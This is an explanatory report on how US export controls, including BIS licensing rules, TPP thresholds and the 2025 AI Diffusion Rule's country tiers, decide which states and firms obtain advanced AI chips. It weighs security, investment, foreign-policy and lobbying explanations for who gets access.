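# How Export Controls Decide Which States and Firms Get Advanced AI Chips

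## What do the controls restrict, and who decides on a license?

The United States uses export controls on AI chips to decide who abroad may obtain the processors that train and run large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the Commerce Department, writes and administers them. The controls began in October 2022 as a measure against China and now affect buyers in dozens of countries. Since November 2026 they also limit remote access, meaning the use of chips over a network, usually by renting them from a data center in another country.

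Some states and firms can order the chips freely, some need a license that BIS will probably grant, and some can expect a refusal. Observers disagree about why buyers are treated differently. They point to how far the US government trusts the buyer, the money and electricity it can offer, its usefulness to American foreign policy, and who lobbied for the sale. Judging between these explanations requires knowing what the rules forbid and who can relax them.

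### Why a few chips matter, and how US law reaches them abroad

Training or running an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. A graphics processing unit (GPU) does this faster than an ordinary processor because it carries out many multiplications at once. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compares the best data center GPUs of three American companies, Nvidia, AMD and Intel. It finds that Nvidia's rivals have narrowed its lead without threatening its dominance, partly because Nvidia's software is better and more widely used. China's Huawei makes a chip only slightly weaker than Nvidia's H200, but its production capacity was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and is forecast to fall to 2.2% in 2027. The controls have force because a buyer who cannot get American chips will struggle to find as many elsewhere.

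Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, so a law that covered only exports from the United States would miss many sales. BIS covers these sales through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, US export law applies to a product made abroad if the product was made directly from certain American technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or an essential piece of that plant's equipment, was. Congress put the same two-part test into a 2024 law on Iran (U.S. Code, *War and National Defense* title). BIS counts even testing machines as essential equipment. American tools and design software are so common in advanced chipmaking that the rule covers practically every advanced AI chip. It applies to these chips wherever in the world they are sent, and BIS kept that scope when it rewrote the controls in November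 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. US law also covers what happens after the first sale, including resale to another country and transfer within the same one.

### One sale, step by step

Suppose an American exporter has an order for H200s from a Chinese cloud company, which wants to install them near Shanghai.

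The exporter starts with the chip. BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which combines speed with the length of the numbers that the chip handles:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate step is one multiplication and one addition, hence the 2. Nvidia advertises the H200 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros in the data. TPP leaves sparsity out, which halves the speed to 1,979 trillion operations, or 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulate steps. So:

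TPP = 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

Sixteen-bit operations give the same result, since the chip does half as many of them at twice the length. When results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts. The main control starts at a TPP of 4,800, and the H200's is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 can also fall under the control if its performance per square millimeter is high enough. Without this rule, a buyer could make up for weaker chips by ordering more of them.

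Whether a chip needs a license also depends on the destination and the buyer. BIS sorts countries into Country Groups. Group A:5 holds close partners such as Germany and gets the most favorable treatment. The D groups hold countries of concern: D:1 for national security, D:4 for missile technology, and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The license requirement for advanced chips covers D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for countries that are also in A:5 or in A:6, a second list of partners. Israel, for instance, is exempt because it is in both D:4 and A:6. In the November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS extended the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion, in which a permitted buyer passes chips to a forbidden one.

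Under the headquarters test, sales to a company require a license, wherever its data center is located, if the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS issued guidance on the test in 2026. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* reports that exporters were to keep seeking licenses for these sales. The guidance did not require genuine data center operators to stop using or servicing chips, at least "until further notice".

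The Shanghai order needs a license for both reasons, unless a license exception applies. An exception lets a sale go ahead without the license it would otherwise need, usually on conditions. In 2023, BIS created an exception called Notified Advanced Computing for certain sales that the exporter reports to BIS beforehand. It does not cover an H200 bound for China, so the exporter has to apply for a license.

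What happens then depends heavily on the license review policy, the standard by which officials judge the application. Under a presumption of approval, the government needs a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant needs a very good reason to hope. Case-by-case review leans neither way. Until January 2026 an H200 for China faced a presumption of denial. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved it to case-by-case review, along with other chips that have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. (On Nvidia's advertised speed, sparsity included, the H200 would have a TPP of 31,664 and miss the ceiling by a wide margin.)

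To qualify for the easier standard, the exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half the amount American customers have received. The buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory must test samples in the United States. The change covers only exports from the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan must be shipped there before it goes to China. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year because it reasoned that firms are more likely to apply when they do not face a presumption of denial. A count of refusals would therefore understate how much a strict policy blocks, because many sellers do not apply.

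Whether a license is required also depends on the buyer. A German company that wants the same chips for its own use in Frankfurt doesn't need one. A Chinese company building there does, and its application still faces a presumption of denial, so on paper it has a better chance of getting an H200 in Shanghai than in Frankfurt. A German company building in Malaysia has needed a license since November 2026, while an American company there does not need one as long as the exporter meets certain reporting requirements.

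Most of these controls date from two rules. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set the first limits on advanced chips for China and on the equipment for making them. BIS argued that such chips help to design weapons of mass destruction and other advanced weapons, and to run high-tech surveillance. The limits applied only to chips that combined high performance with fast connections to other chips, at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia kept selling to China by offering the A800 and H800, near copies of its restricted chips with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS (2023) tightened the limits to catch those chips too, and introduced the headquarters test. It also extended the license requirement from China and Macau to the rest of D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include much of the Middle East, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, as well as Central Asia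 and Vietnam. Buyers there got a presumption of approval unless their headquarters were in Macau or a D:5 country. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a plan to sort all countries into tiers, but it was never enforced, and BIS formally withdrew it in November 2026.

### Who reviews an application

BIS has nine days after registering an application to approve it, announce that it intends to deny it, return it or refer it to other departments. BIS's procedural regulation, *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, gives the Departments of Defense, State and Energy the right to review any application. Defense and State have a larger stake in AI chips than Energy because BIS controls the chips on grounds of "regional stability", which the regulation lists among those two departments' main concerns. Energy looks mostly at nuclear risks. Each department has 30 days to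 recommend approval or denial. A department that misses the deadline counts as having no objection, and one that recommends denial must cite the law and the regulation behind it.

If the departments disagree, the case goes to an interagency Operating Committee, whose chair decides. A dissenting department can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to a review board under the Secretary of Commerce, both of which decide by majority vote, and finally to the President. A Senate-confirmed official must sign the first appeal, and the head of the department must sign later ones, so a hard case moves toward political appointees. The whole process should take no more than 90 days, but the clock can stop while BIS negotiates conditions with the applicant, checks on the buyer, or waits for a foreign government's assurances about how the buyer will use the goods.

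Outsiders see little of how licensing decisions are made. In an article published by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, a former chair of the Operating Committee conceded that the closed-door process does not help companies work out which sales to pursue, even when the parties are the same as before. The law also requires BIS to keep certain licensing information confidential unless disclosure serves the national interest. Explanations of who gets chips therefore have to rely mainly on published rules, announced deals and leaks, since few individual decisions are public.

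Other parts of the government can write the rules that BIS issues, so a rule may reflect their priorities rather than those of BIS. When BIS (2026) released the November rule, it announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. Treasury has no standing right to review license applications. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

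### How much the law leaves to the executive

BIS takes its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in which Congress allowed controls on two main grounds: to restrict goods that would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US security, and to significantly further US foreign policy. Congress also told the executive to weigh the effect on the US economy, preserve the country's technological leadership and keep American firms competitive in world markets. It did not rank these aims, so officials can cite the Act to refuse a sale because the chips might serve a foreign army, or to approve the same sale because American firms need the market. BIS invoked American technological leadership both when it tightened the controls on China in 2023 and when it loosened them in January 2026. A rule's official justification is therefore weak evidence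 of why the government adopted it.

The U.S. Code gives the Commerce Department broad powers. In consultation with other departments, it can require licenses, attach conditions to them, suspend or revoke them, create exceptions "as warranted", and take any other necessary step that the law does not forbid.

Most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before the rule takes effect. The U.S. Code exempts export controls from that requirement and from the general statute that lets courts review agency actions. An exporter whose license application fails can respond to BIS's notice within 20 days and later appeal within the Commerce Department, but it cannot use that statute to challenge the refusal in court. One committee in each chamber of Congress must receive advance notice of changes to the regulations, with an explanation, but the provision doesn't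 give either committee a vote.

BIS defends the exemption by saying it needs to act quickly. It argued that if it had delayed the 2022 rule by six months, Chinese buyers would have used the time to stockpile equipment and parts. Companies replied that rushing causes problems, and one complained that BIS had not seemed ready to explain its own rule. Comments can still change a rule after it takes effect. BIS adopted TPP in 2023 partly because companies had pointed out that the earlier measure relied on the word "operations" without defining it. But BIS largely decides whether and when to request comments. The January 2026 rule and the November rule both took effect on publication, and BIS requested comments only on the November rule, allowing 60 days afterward.

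### Three meanings of "access"

A government that announces "access" to American chips may have only legal permission to buy them, either through a license or under a rule that doesn't require one. Nvidia and its distributors don't have to sell to every permitted buyer. They choose whom to supply and in what order, so a permitted buyer can wait a long time when chips are short. For Chinese buyers of the H200, BIS has made it a condition of the license that other customers are supplied first.

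Once delivered, chips need electricity and a building to house them. Nvidia rates the H200 at up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them would draw up to 70 megawatts, not counting cooling, networking or the rest of the servers. A state can have permission to import far more chips than its grid could run, or it can have spare power but no permission to import them.

A Chinese developer that rented chips in someone else's data center abroad needed no license, delivery or power supply of its own. Del Sozzo and colleagues noted that export controls did not prevent such rentals, and BIS moved to restrict them in November 2026.

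## What are the competing explanations, and how can they be told apart?

The law gives officials so much discretion that the published rules alone cannot explain why one buyer gets chips and another does not. Observers offer four explanations. The security explanation is that access depends on how likely US officials think a state or firm is to misuse chips or let them leak. The capital and energy explanation is that access depends on the money, investment in the United States and electric power a buyer can offer. The foreign-policy explanation is that the United States uses access to reward or bargain for military, diplomatic or trade cooperation. The lobbying explanation is that access depends on pressure from the firms and people who gain from a sale, and on private ties to them.

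All four explanations are about what decides access to chips, which is a separate question from what should decide it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes letting states import the most advanced chips only if an international agency has certified how they regulate frontier AI. Someone could support that plan and still believe that lobbyists decide who gets chips today. Proof that lobbying brought about a sale would not show that the sale was a mistake.

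### Why the United States has something to withhold

Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponised interdependence* that some global networks let one state coerce others. Many scholars of international relations had expected global trade to make states depend on one another, so that none could coerce the rest for long. In these networks, businesses join whichever hub already has the most users, because it is cheaper and better connected. The hub becomes hard to replace, and the state with authority over it can use it as a weapon, which its builders never intended. That state can watch what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

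A state can watch a network's users or exclude them only if it has legal or physical jurisdiction over the network's hub and domestic institutions that can put the hub to use. Farrell and Newman compare two networks to show that both conditions matter. The United States and its allies could watch and exclude users of SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks arrange international payments. The United States could also watch internet users, but it had no institutions for demanding that other states be disconnected.

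Advanced chips meet both conditions. The foreign direct product rule gives the United States jurisdiction over chips made in Taiwan, and BIS is the institution that uses it. Fishman adds in *Foreign Affairs* that controlling a chokepoint requires a near monopoly, and puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at more than 85%.

Chokepoint theory explains why a refusal from Washington hurts, but it is much less useful for predicting whom Washington will refuse. This is because a government could use the same control to keep chips from an enemy, attract investment, win a diplomatic concession or do a company a favor.

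### How each explanation works

BIS offers the security explanation, citing the risk of diversion when it extended the license requirement to five more countries in November 2026. Belfield, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), described the controls of 2022 and 2023 as the "beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime" for chips. The same paper notes that the controls assume someone can verify how a buyer uses chips after the sale, detect diversion through third countries and stop forbidden users from renting equivalent computing power, but provide no means of doing so. Officials therefore have to rely on their trust in the buyer, which outsiders can't easily check.

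"Security" must also be defined narrowly, as the risk of misuse and leakage, or the explanation cannot be tested. Phenomenal World (2025) describes how Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally persuaded President Trump to drop a ban on selling China the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. Huang argued that America was better off if China depended on US-designed chips than if it had none. If that counts as a security reason, security explains both the ban and its removal, and no decision could count against the explanation.

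The capital and energy explanation has less scholarship behind it. According to Belfield, the largest training run by 2030 might need tens of millions of chips, 5 gigawatts of power and cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars, which few states could offer. These figures indicate who could use the chips, but Washington might still refuse a buyer with ample money and electricity. The explanation holds only if American officials want what the buyer has, such as investment in the United States or powered sites abroad for American companies. The 2025 agreement with the United Arab Emirates looks like such an exchange, though it fits the other three explanations too.

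The foreign-policy explanation is closest to chokepoint theory. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. With chips, Washington would offer a license, or threaten to withhold one, to get something that may be unrelated to them. Other states can bargain this way too. Fishman notes that China refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths, which are used in magnets and electronics, and Farrell and Newman (2025) describe a new era in which others do to the United States what it has done to them. A state might therefore get chips because it is a friend of the United States or because it has a chokepoint of its own.

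An episode in June 2026 showed that being an ally does not guarantee better treatment. The Commerce Department required Anthropic, an American AI developer, to obtain licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign from American users, so it disabled the models for everyone, including government users in allied countries. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, conclude that the producing state can withdraw access "without regard to alliances". The episode is weak evidence about chips, because the order covered models and allies lost access partly for a technical reason.

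Journalists have done most to document the lobbying explanation. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, led an aggressive effort to sell more chips to China. Its sources said that Teter spoke several times a day with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lobbying explains a general loosening of controls better than it explains why one buyer does better than another, because Nvidia gains from almost any sale. Differences between buyers would have to come from some other inequality, such as a bigger market or a better-connected middleman. Some firms also gain when a sale is refused, as a cloud company might if a foreign rival has to go without chips.

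| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Access tightens after evidence of smuggling and loosens when safeguards improve, for rich and poor buyers alike | BIS eases the rules for a buyer whose risk has not fallen, or refuses one with strong safeguards |
| Capital and energy | Access grows with the investment and power on offer | A major investor waits while a comparable state that offered nothing gets chips |
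| Foreign policy | Access changes with diplomatic relations, often alongside a trade deal or summit | A state does what Washington asked and gets nothing, or keeps its access through a serious quarrel |
| Lobbying | Rules change after interested firms press for it, in ways that suit their business | Officials refuse a sale that powerful firms pushed hard for, or approve one that nobody pushed for |

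### A license in the "Protection for Sale" model

The standard economic model of lobbying comes from Grossman and Helpman (1994), in *Protection for Sale*. It concerns trade policy. Suppose domestic producers want a tariff on competing imports. The tariff would raise their profits and everyone else's prices, so they offer politicians contributions in return for it. Gawande, Krishna and Olarreaga (2009), in *What Governments Maximize and Why*, write the government's objective as:

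G = aW + ΣCᵢ

W is the welfare of the whole population, Cᵢ is the contribution from lobby i, and a is how much the government values a dollar of public welfare relative to a dollar of contributions. Each lobby maximizes its own welfare minus what it pays. If a is 1, the lobbies must pay as much as the tariff costs the public, and if a is 10, ten times as much.

A chip license fits the model if W includes national security. Suppose that approving a sale would earn the seller $10 billion but leave the country as a whole worse off by an amount L, even after counting the seller's profit. The seller would pay up to $10 billion for the license, and the government would want at least a × L. They can strike a bargain if:

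a × L ≤ $10 billion

With *a* at 10, the government would approve the sale as long as the net loss to the country was no more than $1 billion. Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale*, fitted the model to American non-tariff import barriers in 1983. They estimated a weight of about 0.98 on welfare and 0.02 on contributions, which makes *a* about 49. At that value, the government would approve the sale only if the net loss was no more than about $204 million. Lobbying could change such a government's decision in a close case, but could not get a license approved if the government thought the sale would do great harm.

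AI chip controls are very different from the import barriers of 1983, and a, the weight a government gives to welfare, could be lower for them. Gawande and colleagues estimated a for 54 countries and found that it was higher where more of the population was informed, and voters know much less about chip licenses than about the price of everyday goods such as shoes.

L is harder to estimate. Economists can estimate what a tariff costs from prices and quantities, but nobody has a comparable way to put a dollar value on the security risk of a chip sale. A defender of a license can therefore assume that L is tiny, while a critic can assume that it is huge and conclude that officials sold out, and the model gives no way to tell who is right.

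The model also leaves out persuasion. Nvidia's spending on lobbyists is not a contribution to officials in the model's sense, and $10 million is very little compared with the value of hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Teter's calls and Huang's visits may have mattered more because they changed what officials believed about W. An official who accepts Huang's argument can approve a sale without receiving anything and honestly give national interest as the reason, even though lobbying caused the decision.

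### Why the explanations are hard to separate

Rich allies tend to have money to invest, working customs services, close ties to Washington and large orders that make sellers eager to help. Their access to chips therefore fits every explanation and can't show which one is right. Wealth makes the explanations especially hard to separate because a state that can invest heavily in America is usually also a big customer for Nvidia.

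Goldberg and Maggi found American trade barriers broadly consistent with the lobbying model, but said that strictly speaking they had not tested it, because they had no well-specified alternative to compare it with. Much commentary on chip deals has the same flaw, because commentators show that a deal fits one explanation without checking whether another would have predicted the same thing.

Official reasons do not settle the matter either, because officials can choose them after making the decision. Outsiders usually cannot see the license files. In a rare exception, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records of licenses for China on November 19, 2026. According to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips and BIS had approved 879,868, about a quarter. These totals make it hard to argue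 that BIS approved everything or nothing, but they do not show why it approved one order and not another.

### Which evidence separates them best

The order of events can rule out some stories. The released records cover approvals from December 2025 through May 2026, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports, but BIS did not publish its easier review policy for the H200 until January 2026. If the December approvals included H200s, officials had decided to sell before they issued the rule that justified selling. (The entries carry the label "Approved, not shipped", so the records cannot date any deliveries.)

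Inquisitr notes that Tencent and Alibaba, which received approval for 150,000 and 75,000 chips, are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. This is weaker evidence against the security explanation than it appears, because some of the approved buyers were added to the list only after BIS had cleared their licenses. In those cases BIS did not override a listing, though it may have overridden a private warning from the Defense Department, which has the right to review applications.

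Dates can mislead when the bargain is private. A state may announce an investment before it gets a license because an official has already promised the license. Accounts from inside the process can help. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressured staff to speed up approvals. If they are right, the staff's security review did not determine how quickly licenses were approved. But Kessler could have been responding to Nvidia, to a diplomatic timetable or to an order from the President.

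The conditions attached to an approval are often better evidence of officials' motives than the announcement, because they show what officials chose to require. Inspections and limits on customers suggest a security motive, a promised data center in Ohio suggests an interest in attracting investment, and a tariff cut suggests foreign policy goals. A condition deserves more weight if it is hard to meet and someone checks compliance. The H200 conditions of January 2026 suggest mixed motives, since independent testing and customer screening fit a concern with security, while the rule that sales must not delay American orders protects domestic buyers. Lobbying is harder to detect this way, but a list of conditions that the seller could already meet would be a suspicious sign.

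The most useful cases are those where the explanations predict different outcomes. Farrell and Newman chose finance and the internet partly because American market size and military power could not explain why Washington was able to cut states off from one network but not the other. For chips, a poor, neutral state with excellent customs controls would be a good test, since only the security explanation implies that it has much chance of getting them. A distrusted buyer that orders many chips but invests nothing in the United States would help separate the lobbying explanation from the capital one.

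Even a case that clearly supports one explanation covers only one decision, and other decisions may have different causes. Security concerns could determine which countries need a license, while lobbying determines which of them get an exception.

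## How did the January 2025 rule rank countries by trust?

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration published a rule setting how many AI chips buyers in each country could have. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three tiers, mainly citing the risk of diversion and misuse. It is a good test of the security explanation because it is the fullest official attempt to allocate chips on security grounds. BIS never enforced the rule, so it can show only how officials meant to treat buyers.

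Earlier controls aimed to keep even small numbers of chips away from the armed forces and intelligence services of certain countries. By 2025 BIS was also worried about clusters in any country that were large enough to train the most advanced AI models. It argued that any export carries some risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer is an approved firm in an allied country with strong export controls. It also cited public reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries the controls did not cover. The rule therefore required a license to export advanced chips anywhere, but exempted the buyers BIS trusted most.

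### The three tiers

The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 others. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. A company in the top tier could buy any number of chips without a license if it and its ultimate parent were both headquartered in the tier. It also had to certify that it would not pass the chips to anyone outside the tier, or rent them to outsiders for training the most advanced models.

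The bottom tier was Country Group D:5 and Macau, where BIS kept the existing presumption of denial. The remaining countries, well over 100, fell into the middle tier, including Poland, Switzerland, India, Israel, Singapore, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. Polish, Swiss and Indian buyers had not needed a license before, while Emirati buyers had needed one but with a presumption of approval. Under the rule, they would all face the same cap.

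BIS gave two criteria for the top tier. The government had to have taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and the country had to have an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI to further the shared security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies.

The tiers also governed who could hold the weights of the most advanced closed models. A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine its output. The rule required a license to export unpublished weights if the model was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, unless an open model was already as good. A top-tier firm could store such weights in a middle-tier country if the facility was secure enough, but license applications from middle-tier firms faced a presumption of denial.

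### What a middle-tier country could buy

BIS would presume approval of license applications for a middle-tier country until the chips it had licensed there reached a total of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027. After that, it would refuse them.

The rule gives its limits only in TPP, but they are easier to picture in H100s, the Nvidia chip that most buyers wanted when officials were drafting it. The H100 has the same processor as the H200 and less memory, so its TPP is also 15,832:

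790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips

The rule's other limits are also close to round numbers of H100s, such as 1,700, 40,000 and 320,000. Officials probably chose the number of chips first and then converted it to TPP. Because the limits were set in TPP, more powerful chips would use them up faster. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the same cap would have allowed only about 22,000 of them.

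Every middle-tier country got the same amount, roughly one H100 for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 11 in Malta. To stop buyers from reserving their country's share with speculative orders, BIS required a real purchase order with each application, and licenses would generally lapse after a year.

Under an exemption for small orders, a buyer outside the bottom tier could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license. The seller had to ship directly, not through a distributor. BIS applied the limit to all companies with the same ultimate parent combined, so a company could not get more by setting up subsidiaries. Exempt chips would not have used up any of the country's cap, because BIS planned to count only licensed chips.

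A government could also get up to double its country's cap, or about 99,800 H100s, by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. The State and Commerce Departments would lead the talks. The rule did not specify what a government had to promise beyond protection "consistent with U.S. national security interests". The list of qualifying countries was empty when BIS published it.

### How a firm could get more than its country

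BIS had already opened a separate route for individual companies. Its Validated End User program let approved firms in China and India receive certain controlled goods without a license for each shipment. In October 2024, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended the program to data centers in countries where advanced chips required a license, except those in D:5. An approved operator could receive chips quickly but needed separate permission to pass them to anyone else.

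The Diffusion Rule split this approval into a universal version for firms headquartered in the top tier and a national version for firms from anywhere outside the bottom tier.

Universal approval let a firm build data centers anywhere except D:5 countries and Macau. In return, it had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the top tier and put no more than 7% in any one country outside that tier. An American firm also had to keep at least half in the United States. The firm had to give BIS 180 days' notice before any chips went to a new data center.

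National approval let a company receive chips in one country, and each approved company had its own limit. The limit started at 633 million TPP in early 2025, about 40,000 H100s, and rose to 5.064 billion in 2027, about 320,000. BIS chose these figures to keep each company about 12 months behind the cluster size that BIS expected the most advanced models to need. A country could have several approved companies, and chips under national approval did not count toward the country's cap, so the cap mainly limited buyers that BIS had not vetted.

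| Route | Who could use it | Most chips allowed, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Top-tier exception | Top-tier firms buying for use in the top tier | No limit |
| Small orders | Any buyer outside the bottom tier | About 1,700 a year per parent company |
| Ordinary license | Buyers in a middle-tier country | About 49,900 for the whole country through 2027 |
| Ordinary license, after government assurances | Buyers in a middle-tier country | Up to about 99,800 for the whole country |
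| National approval | Vetted firms from outside the bottom tier | About 40,000 per firm and country in early 2025, rising to 320,000 |
| Universal approval | Vetted firms from the top tier | 7% of the firm's total in any one middle-tier country |

A data center had to meet FedRAMP High, the security standard for cloud services that handle the US government's most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited auditor had to confirm this every year. The server halls could not have windows. The site needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Firms had to vet anyone with unescorted access and exclude people who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of a D:5 country. They had to report the chips in each facility twice a year. Applicants for national approval also had to explain how they would verify that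 chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

Some of the other conditions had less to do with leaks. An approved firm had to follow American restrictions on investing in Chinese technology as if it were an American company. It had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from D:5 companies. It also had to ensure that nobody used its chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance or the repression of democracy.

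Good security might not have been enough to get a firm national approval. The rule's guidelines said that a firm from a middle-tier country was eligible only if its government had an arrangement with the United States, and that the firm could lose its approval if either government ended it. (Elsewhere the rule says only that Washington "may" seek assurances before approving a firm.)

### An example: 100,000 chips in Poland

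Take a Polish cloud company that wanted to build a data center near Warsaw with 100,000 H100s, or 1.5832 billion TPP.

At 1,700 chips a year, the company would have needed 59 years to get 100,000 chips through small orders. Ordinary licenses could have supplied 49,900 chips if nobody else in Poland had received any. If the Polish government had given assurances and the United States had doubled the cap in return, the company could have had 99,798. It could have bought the remaining 202 under the small-order exemption, but every other Polish buyer without special approval would have been limited to small orders until 2028.

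National approval was the company's realistic route. It would have allowed 99,955 H100s by the end of 2025 and the last 45 in January 2026. A data center with 100,000 B200s instead would have totaled about 3.6 billion TPP, and the company could not have finished it until the last quarter of 2026.

Even then, it could not have used the chips for everything. An approved firm could not train a model covered by the weight controls in a middle-tier country without further permission from BIS. At 16-bit precision an H100 performs up to 989.5 trillion operations per second. If the company got 40% of that in practice, a reasonable figure for a large training run, the time needed to reach 10²⁶ operations would be:

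10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The data center could therefore have crossed the threshold in a month, which made the ban on doing so a real restriction. The company could still have trained smaller models, run existing ones for customers, and fine-tuned a covered model using no more than a quarter of the operations it took to train the model originally.

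Alternatively, a foreign cloud company with universal approval could have built the data center, but the 7% limit would have required it to own the equivalent of about 1.43 million H100s in total. Poland could therefore have hosted a very large American company's chips much more easily than a mid-sized French company's.

### Did the tiers follow security or alliance?

BIS published no assessments of individual countries, and critics objected to this from the start. A middle-tier government could not tell from the rule whether it had fallen short on customs enforcement or politics, or what it would have to change to move up.

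Formal alliance with the United States doesn't explain which countries were in the top tier. Only 13 of NATO's 32 members were, including the United States itself. The 19 left out included Poland, the Baltic states, Portugal and Greece. The tier did include Ireland, which is militarily neutral, and Taiwan, which has no defense treaty with the United States. Country Group A:5, BIS's existing list of close partners, doesn't explain the choice either. India, Switzerland and Poland were all in A:5 but were left out of the top tier, while Taiwan was included despite being only in A:6.

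The list looks more like a group of states whose help Washington especially needed or valued. It included all the members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. It also included the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whose companies make the equipment, memory and processors the AI chip industry depends on, and whose cooperation makes American controls on China much more effective. This is an inference from the names, and it does not explain every choice, such as why Spain was included and Portugal was not.

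The wording of the criteria also suggests that BIS considered more than security. In the part of the rule on chips, the second criterion concerned common security and foreign policy interests. In the part on model weights, BIS justified the same list of countries by citing an ecosystem that would encourage uses with "significant economic benefits". Keeping the same list while changing the criterion would be odd if BIS had ranked countries against a fixed standard.

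Security better explains how the rule treated buyers within the middle tier. Unvetted buyers could get small quantities without a license and moderate quantities with one, while firms that accepted audits and inspections could get far more. BIS based the limits for those firms on its forecast of what training would require. But the rule gave every middle-tier country the same cap, including Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, and it is hard to believe that officials thought the risk was the same in both.

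Money and electricity had no formal role in the rule. A country could not raise its cap by investing in the United States, and a firm with spare power got no more chips than one without it. Lobbying does not explain the rule well either. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* notes that the administration issued the rule despite opposition from chip and AI executives, who said it would stifle development.

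Security explains why the rule existed and how a firm could earn more chips. Political closeness, in a looser sense than formal alliance, better explains which countries were in the top tier, although the published criteria don't account for several countries' places. Because the rule also required government assurances, a firm with excellent security could still miss out if its government was on bad terms with Washington.

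### Objections and replies

European Union officials feared that the rule would limit access to chips they needed, according to Morrison Foerster. Ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier, although goods are supposed to move freely between all of them. A German company that bought chips under the top-tier exception could not have sent them to its subsidiary in Poland without permission from BIS.

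The rule itself contained a partial answer. It put no new limits on using AI models over the internet, and the Polish subsidiary could have rented the German company's chips for anything except training the most advanced models. That access would have met most ordinary business needs, but it would not have satisfied a government that wanted large data centers on its own territory. It also did not explain why chips were riskier in Warsaw than in Berlin.

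The caps on Switzerland, India and Israel drew a similar objection, because all three had close ties to the United States and had been able to buy chips without a license. A defender could reply that the cap did not limit vetted firms, and that an approved Indian company could have had 320,000 H100s in India by 2027. BIS also argued that the caps would encourage companies to seek approval and accept the better security it required. That incentive makes sense if a company can control what approval depends on, but an Indian company could not negotiate an agreement between two governments. The rule also posed a problem for investors, because BIS had not set the caps for the years after 2027 and promised only to review them annually, though a large data center may need new chips for much longer.

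Critics also warned that buyers who could not get enough American chips would turn to China. In the short run, China had few to sell because Huawei's production lagged far behind Nvidia's. The rule also discouraged companies from buying them, since a firm that depended on advanced Chinese chips could not become a validated end user. The warning is more convincing over a longer period, because a government whose supply Washington has capped once has reason to want a second supplier, even an inferior one. The cap would also have helped Chinese firms find customers as their production grew.

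### How the rule ended

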